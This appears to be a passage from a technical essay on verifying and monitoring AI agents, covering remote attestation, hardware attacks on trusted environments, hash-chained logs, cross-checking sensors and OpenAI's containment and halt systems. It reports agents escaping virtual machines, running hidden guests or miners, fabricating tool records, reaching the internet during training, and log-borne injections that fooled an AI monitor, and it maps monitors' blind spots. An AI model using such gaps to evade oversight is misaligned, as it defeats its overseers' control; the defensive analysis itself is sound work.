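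Measurement can continue after start-up. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can hash programs as the computer opens them and add the results to a TPM register. Keylime, an open-source project, repeatedly requests signed reports and compares them with approved values. A monitor using both can detect an unapproved program started weeks later. It would still miss an attack that changed an approved program only in memory, because the file on disk would have the same hash.

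### What a valid report proves

If every check succeeds, the verifier has good evidence that approved software was loaded on a particular machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes a similarly careful claim about confidential computing, that the system "was launched with the approved software state" in a genuine protected environment. It adds that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware design, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the manufacturer.

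A valid report does not show that the software later behaved acceptably. Forough and colleagues explain that protected hardware will correctly run an agent with harmful goals, and that a model poisoned during training will pass attestation. The ROME agent could have mined cryptocurrency on a machine whose start-up software was exactly as expected.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used confidential computing on Amazon's cloud to prove that an agent's answer had passed through a particular guardrail, a program that checks answers for safety. In simulated attacks, their verification detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the signed report and all 100 changes to the agent's answer. But Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, identified only 54% of the unsafe content in their test data. A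 user could therefore receive valid proof that the guardrail had checked an answer, even though the guardrail had wrongly judged that answer safe. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes "behavioural attestation", which also covers what agents do on shared scientific computers. Its system, AEGIS, gives each agent a list of permitted files, tools and network addresses. A sensor on each computer records the agent's system calls and sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which can suspend or stop the agent's job. In the paper's tests, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack, usually within a second, and raised no false alarms on harmless work.

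AEGIS's list of permitted actions detected 75% of the attacks by itself, and adding a search for known attack patterns raised that to 100%. That search may do worse against an unfamiliar attack. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not start with administrator rights, but many coding agents have them. They call AEGIS attestation, but it is closer to ordinary monitoring with signed logs. The reliability of its evidence still depends on the kernel and the sensor, which measured boot could check.

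A valid report also does not rule out activity on another machine. At MITRE, every registered virtual machine could have passed attestation while the intruders' unregistered ones ran on the same servers, because nobody knew those machines existed. A company can partly fix this by refusing network access and credentials to any machine that has not passed. But a guest that shares an approved host's network connection, as the Curly COMrades guests did, might still get through.

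Attestation is more useful against a substituted service, such as the easier targets that OpenAI's agents built. A signed measurement of the target could have revealed the switch if it came from the machine the agent was actually attacking.

### When the approved software keeps changing

Attestation suits a machine whose software rarely changes, such as a payment terminal. A coding agent may install packages every few minutes and run programs it has just written. If the verifier compares one hash of the whole machine with an approved value, almost every legitimate change will cause a false alarm.

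Measuring components separately greatly reduces the number of approved values a verifier needs. Suppose a machine has 20 packages, each with three approved versions. The packages can be combined in 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways, too many to approve one by one. If the machine records each package on its own line of the log, the verifier needs only 60 approved values.

Starting a separate confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds in tests by Bodea and colleagues, too long to repeat whenever one agent starts another. Omega therefore uses a related method that measures the stable platform once, reuses that result, and adds measurements only for new components.

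Separate measurements cannot verify code that the agent writes itself, because nobody has approved its hash in advance. It is better to leave that code off the approved list and attest the software that records and restricts it, such as the kernel, the logging program and the network filter. Jin and colleagues do something similar by measuring the guardrail and then loading the developer's private agent.

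This works only if the agent cannot alter the measured parts once they are running. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run arbitrary commands in the protected environment might bypass the guardrail, and suggest loading only instructions that cannot execute as programs. That would rule out most coding agents. Omega's separation of privilege levels is more practical for coding agents. However, Bodea and colleagues assume a component keeps behaving as measured, and do not defend against it being compromised later.

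The added time and expense depend on the design. In the guardrail experiment, checks and answers took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine, and producing each signed report added about a tenth of a second. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour ($0.192 instead of about $0.01), mainly because the protected environment needed more memory. The relative increase would probably be smaller for a company that already rents large servers.

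### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A report can be genuine, fresh and correct but describe a different machine from the one the agent is using. Birkholz and colleagues require verifiers to guard against this. They add that a manufacturer's endorsement may not be enough, because a company may want to admit only its own laptops, not every healthy laptop of the same make. A verifier can instead store the keys of individual machines.

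The connection also needs protection. In Omega, the signed report includes the hash of a public key, and the user then uses that key to set up an encrypted connection. Another computer could forward the report, but without the matching private key it could not read or answer what the user sends next.

Cloud customers also have to confirm where a machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 assessment by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses confidential computing, compares the three largest providers. According to the assessment, a report from a confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud identified genuine Intel hardware and the expected firmware but carried no Google signature placing the machine in a Google data centre. The same firmware on privately owned hardware would produce a matching report. Google does sign reports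 for a separate service that runs containers.

Microsoft's virtual TPM has a certificate showing that the machine is in Microsoft's cloud, but the processor's own report covers Microsoft's software layer and not the customer's operating system. Amazon signs its Nitro reports itself, so they are simple to check, but the customer has to trust Amazon for everything. Intel has published a standard way for any data centre operator to vouch for particular processors, though the tools for it were not yet available when the assessment was published. Google was reportedly working on its own solution.

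### Physical attacks and the manufacturers' response

Research from 2025 weakened the assumption that the signing keys are safe inside the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attack that the researchers disclosed in October 2025. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted keys used in Intel's attestation system from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false reports for unprotected machines. They also presented an NVIDIA graphics processor's report from another computer as their own, and the software they tested accepted it.

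Both processor manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's position on physical attacks unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no fix. They had said the same about Battering RAM, a related attack. SecurityWeek reported that Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically, and that the researchers who developed Battering RAM confirmed no software or firmware update could stop it.

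AMD does sometimes fix a problem it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates against a different attack that also required physical access, including one released in December 2025.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where an attacker would have to get past the guards and tamper with a working server. But as Chuang and colleagues point out, many customers adopted confidential computing so that they would not have to trust whoever owns the server. For those customers, protection that doesn't cover the owner's physical access lacks much of what they wanted. Chuang and colleagues describe remedies, such as verifying that a machine is in a secure location or accepting reports only from listed processors in such places, but both make customers rely partly on the operator again.

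Some attacks don't require physical access. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a flaw that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestation reports by tampering with a server's start-up firmware. AMD's design is supposed to withstand malicious firmware, so this flaw, unlike the physical attacks, broke a protection the company had promised.

An AI agent working through a shell cannot attach equipment to a server, and it would not normally control the host's firmware. Attacks that require physical access or control of the firmware therefore matter most when the machine's owner is under suspicion, for example when a regulator wants proof of which model a company is running. For a company checking its own agents, the greater risks are that the verifier accepts reports from the wrong machine or that an agent takes over approved software after it has loaded.

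## Keeping independent records and comparing them

Remote attestation covers the software that a known machine has loaded. A monitor needs activity records to find out what an agent did with that software or whether it used an unlisted machine. Any single record can be incomplete or false, so the monitor should have several that fail in different ways and be able to detect tampering.

### Making later changes detectable

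A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect changes to old entries. It links the entries with the same hashing rule that a TPM uses for its registers:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry i)

Here h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, so the latest hash depends on every entry in the log.

The toy hash function from the attestation example (join two numbers, divide by 97 and keep the remainder) can illustrate this with three entries, each written as a two-digit code. In the altered log, someone has replaced a visit to an unapproved website with a visit to an approved one.

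| Original entry | Hash | Altered entry | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task started (12) | H(0012) = 12 | Task started (12) | H(0012) = 12 |
| Unapproved website (36) | H(1236) = 72 | Approved website (35) | H(1235) = 71 |
| Task finished (58) | H(7258) = 80 | Task finished (58) | H(7158) = 77 |

Whoever changed the second entry could also recalculate the hashes after it, so nothing in the altered log looks wrong by itself. But if another machine has kept the original final value, 80, the altered log's 77 will not match it. With a real hash function, it is infeasible to find different entries that produce the original final value.

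Keeping a copy of the latest hash outside the log also protects the end of the log. If the last entry is deleted, the remaining hashes are all still correct, so only someone who knows the deleted entry's hash would notice. Entries added since the last outside copy don't have this protection, so copying the latest hash every minute is safer than copying it once a day.

A hash chain detects changes to existing entries, so it can't catch an entry that was false when written. The OpenAI agents that produced false tool records in July added them as new entries. If OpenAI had linked that transcript in a hash chain, the chain would have preserved the false results along with the true ones, and every later check would have passed. It would have helped only against the agents that tried to edit or delete older entries.

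CloudTrail, Amazon's log of requests to a customer's cloud account, has a system of this kind. If the customer turns on validation, CloudTrail produces a digest file every hour with a hash of each log file it has delivered and the hash and signature of the previous digest. Amazon signs each digest with a key that the customer never holds, so someone who edits a log file can calculate its new hash but cannot sign a digest that contains it.

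CloudTrail also delivers a digest for an hour with no activity, so the customer can tell an inactive hour from one whose records are missing. But the digests normally go into the same storage as the logs, so an agent with permission to delete files there could destroy both. The customer would then know that records were missing but not what they had contained.

### What each sensor can establish

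A log's integrity matters less if its sensor was in the wrong place to begin with. The sensors available for an agent in a rented virtual machine differ in what they can establish and in how easily the agent could interfere with them:

| Source of the record | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Beyond the agent's control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the agent | Which tools the agent called and what they returned | What those tools went on to do | Yes, if it runs on a separate machine |
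| Guest operating system | Which processes ran and which files they used | What happened inside a further guest | Not if the agent has administrator rights |
| Hypervisor | How much processor time, memory and disk the guest used | What the guest used them for | Yes, unless the agent escapes from the guest |
| Network | Which addresses exchanged data, when and how much | Which program sent it, and what encrypted traffic contained | Yes, if the equipment is outside the guest |
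| Billing system | Which machines the account paid for, and for how long | What those machines did | Yes, unless the agent reaches the provider's own systems |

Sensors farther from the agent are generally harder for it to alter but reveal less about what it was doing, as with the firewall in the ROME case.

Billing records can reveal an extra machine, but not a hidden guest inside a machine that the company already rents. Customers usually rent a machine of fixed size by the hour or second and pay the same whether it is busy or idle, so the guest adds nothing to the bill. The hypervisor's measurements of processor use are better for detecting hidden guests.

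A sensor outside the virtual machine also needs its own protection, because an agent may be able to escape the machine. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes a 2026 test in which an agent escaped a standard virtual machine when asked to.

### Reading a guest's memory from outside

Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, proposed a way to get more detail from the hypervisor. They began with a familiar trade-off. A monitor inside a computer can observe a great deal, but an intruder who takes over the computer can disable it. A monitor on the network is safer but observes little.

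In virtual machine introspection, the monitor runs outside the guest and reads the guest's memory and processor state through the hypervisor. An intruder would have to escape from the guest to reach the monitor.

The hypervisor supplies bytes without their meaning, so the monitor has to interpret them. On a PC processor, the four bytes that spell "TOWN" can also represent the number 1,314,344,788 or part of a program. To list the guest's running processes, the monitor has to know where that version of the kernel keeps its process list and how it arranges each record.

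A monitor that reads a system's raw memory has to work out what the bytes mean, a problem researchers call the semantic gap. A kernel update or an intruder who controls the kernel can change how the data is arranged, and the monitor might then read every byte correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, interpreted the guest's memory using an existing tool for analysing crashed Linux machines. One of its checks queried the guest's own programs about running processes and network connections, then compared their output with what Livewire had found in memory. A process that appeared in memory but not in the programs' output suggested a rootkit. Livewire detected several rootkits of the time.

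If an agent starts a second guest inside its own, the monitor has to interpret the inner guest's memory too, which requires knowledge of another kernel. Confidential computing encrypts the guest's memory, which rules out introspection.

### Accounting for 64 processor-hours

Comparing records is useful even when none of them shows what a program was doing. For example, a company's cloud bill might show 64 processor-hours for one day, from renting an eight-processor machine for eight hours. If the approved jobs account for 40 of those processor-hours, the other 24 are unexplained.

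A mismatch between the two records can have many innocent explanations. Someone may have left the machine on after the last job. A job may have crashed and restarted, with only the successful attempt on the list. The machine also needs time to start up and install updates. The two records may also measure different things. A bill may count virtual processors, two of which often share one physical core, and it may calculate daily totals in another time zone.

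Suppose the company checks these possibilities and finds the following:

| | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Cloud bill | 64 |
| Approved jobs | 40 |
| Machine left on for two hours after the last job | 16 |
| First attempt at a job that crashed | 5 |
| Start-up and software updates | 1 |
| Still unexplained | 2 |

Suspicious explanations, such as a stolen credential, unauthorised mining or a hidden environment, deserve much weight only now. The guest's process log and the network log for the same hours could help to distinguish them. Even a gap of two processor-hours could matter, because the Curly COMrades intruders needed only a small guest to keep their access to a network. If the company ignored every gap below 5% of the bill, one processor could do unapproved work for 3.2 hours a day without prompting an investigation.

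The totals can also match when something is wrong. If an approved job reserved ten processor-hours but used only six, unapproved work could use the other four. The company should therefore compare individual jobs and machines, as MITRE's responders did with their two inventories. The list of approved jobs must also come from a source other than the agent, or the agent could add a job to make the figures match.

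### Checking an agent's records against one another

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply consistency checks to the software that runs an agent. This software writes a record whenever information moves between the model's current context, its saved history, its long-term memory and the outside environment. The software writes the records rather than the model because a model may misreport what it did. It then links them in a hash chain and stores them where the agent cannot edit them.

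For example, a user might approve one payment. The agent makes the payment, but an error then returns the agent to an earlier point. It pays again using the same approval. A list of tool calls would contain two payments, each with a genuine approval. Shah and Kathrotia's records also count how often the agent has used each approval, so a simple rule detects the repetition.

They tested their system on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault:

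| Records used | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A standard format for tracing agents | 28 of 120 | 42 of 120 |
| Tool calls only | 20 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| The new records, checked by fixed rules | 110 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| The new records, with some checks by an AI model | 118 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The improvement is large, but the tested faults came from six families that the new records were meant to expose, so an unfamiliar fault might be harder to detect. The lack of false alarms in 120 harmless runs also doesn't rule out a false alarm rate of 1%, because a system with that rate would still have about a 30% chance of producing none.

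The fixed checks typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond, and each record averaged about 500 bytes. Shah and Kathrotia accept that an agent could still act through a channel that the software does not log. A hidden guest could be such a channel.

### Telemetry that declares its own coverage

An empty log can mean that nothing happened or that the sensor stopped working. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a system that distinguishes the two. The system is designed for AI agents that run cloud services and rely on logs to diagnose faults, but anyone monitoring an agent has the same problem.

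Each source numbers its records, signs them in batches and links the batches in a hash chain. A collector regularly sends the latest hash to separate storage. When someone asks about a period, a program checks the signatures, the numbering, the chain and the separately stored hashes. It labels the records as complete, truncated, tampered with or containing a gap.

The system detected all 500 changes that He and Yu made to stored records. It also correctly certified in all 60 cases that a healthy service had recorded no fault, whereas AI models using ordinary logs wrongly blamed the service 26.7% of the time. In 30 further trials, He and Yu interrupted the network so that records went missing, and the system reported a gap or a truncated record every time.

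These results mainly confirm that the program runs its checks correctly. A "complete" label covers only the sources that belong to the system. He and Yu state that it gives no assurance about activity that no sensor records or about a source that an intruder controls. If a hidden guest had no sensor, the records from every known machine could be complete and still contain nothing about its activity.

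When the monitor is an AI model, even an accurate log can mislead it, because the logged text may contain an attacker's instructions to the model. The researchers He and Yu hid 50 such instructions in web requests and error messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, followed 39 of them when it read plain text logs, and wrongly reported that all was well. It followed none when the logs used the researchers' own format, which keeps free text apart from the main records. Newer models may be harder to fool with ordinary logs.

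In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) list compromised operational evidence as a threat to agents that run networks and cloud services. They argue that an agent with more freedom to act needs both stronger evidence for its decisions and safeguards enforced by something other than the agent.

### Why sensors can agree and be wrong

Agreement between two sensors is strong evidence only if they would not both be wrong in the same way. At MITRE, an administrator who checked the console against the hypervisor's web page would have had only one source of evidence, because both relied on the same management records.

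If two sensors each miss 10% of incidents and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only 1% of incidents. But if half of each sensor's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a machine that neither was set up to monitor, both will miss every incident in that blind spot, which is 5% of the total, plus a few others by chance. Together they then miss about 5.3% of incidents, more than five times as many as before, even though each sensor still misses 10% on its own.

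Sensors can share an error for less obvious reasons. They may use the same clock, send their data through the same collector, or depend on the same administrator's credential. Two AI monitors built on the same model may misread a transcript in the same way. A defender can find some of these weaknesses by starting a harmless, unlisted virtual machine and checking which sensors report it.

### Why most alarms may be false

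Comparing more records also produces more mismatches, most of which have harmless causes. If one session in 100,000 is bad, a monitor that detects 99% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 100 false alarms for each true one.

A larger share of the same monitor's alarms are true where bad behaviour is common. In a test where one session in 100 is bad, 100,000 sessions would produce 990 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about 91% would be true. A monitor that works well in a laboratory test, where researchers plant many bad sessions, may therefore overwhelm staff with false alarms in ordinary use.

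Requiring two sensors to agree can help, depending on whether they share errors. The figures below are for 100,000 sessions, one of them bad, and two sensors that are each as accurate as the monitor above:

| Condition for an alarm | Expected true alarms | Expected false alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor flags the session | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| Both flag it, and their errors are unrelated | 0.98 | 0.1 | 91% |
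| Both flag it, but half their false alarms have a shared cause | about 0.98 | about 50 | 2% |

Requiring the sensors to agree would be a mistake when only one of them can observe the activity. A hidden guest might appear only in the hypervisor's measurements. In that case the mismatch is itself the evidence, and someone has to investigate it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that investigates in stages. Lightweight detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which use more computing power and read the agent's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the system needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors.

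OpenAI has not published false alarm rates for the stages. If 100 false alarms reached staff and each took the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows before a pause, clearing them would take 50 hours of work.

### OpenAI's containment and halt system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now protects its most advanced models from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes its contents. Training takes place behind three barriers. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and controls on the network and cloud account cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

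OpenAI keeps testing these barriers by having its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These findings support using several barriers, with a monitor in case they all fail.

OpenAI monitors all use of its most advanced models in research. If the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and the job stops automatically. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in their test were in the monitoring OpenAI had in July, according to Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed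 the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, although METR has not checked this.

On 20 September, with the newer arrangements in place, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

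OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model use across the company's research computers and can halt it within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the software running a model checks whether a job still has permission when the job asks for output. The software refuses if someone has stopped the job, or if Control Room has failed, been switched off or been tampered with. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

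This design does not require each researcher to add a stop function to their own program. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. In September, most of the delay came after the monitor detected the problem, so faster decisions would have helped more than a faster switch. Stopping the model's output also does not by itself end programs the agent has already started, such as a miner or another virtual machine.

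Once OpenAI's staff start using a model in their everyday work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI still monitors all use of its most advanced models at this stage, but it relies less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour and on classifiers that block dangerous requests.

Control Room's list of research jobs could also serve as the record of approved jobs in a comparison like the one with the cloud bill. The list alone would probably not reveal a copy of a model running on other software, because that software would not need to request Control Room's permission.
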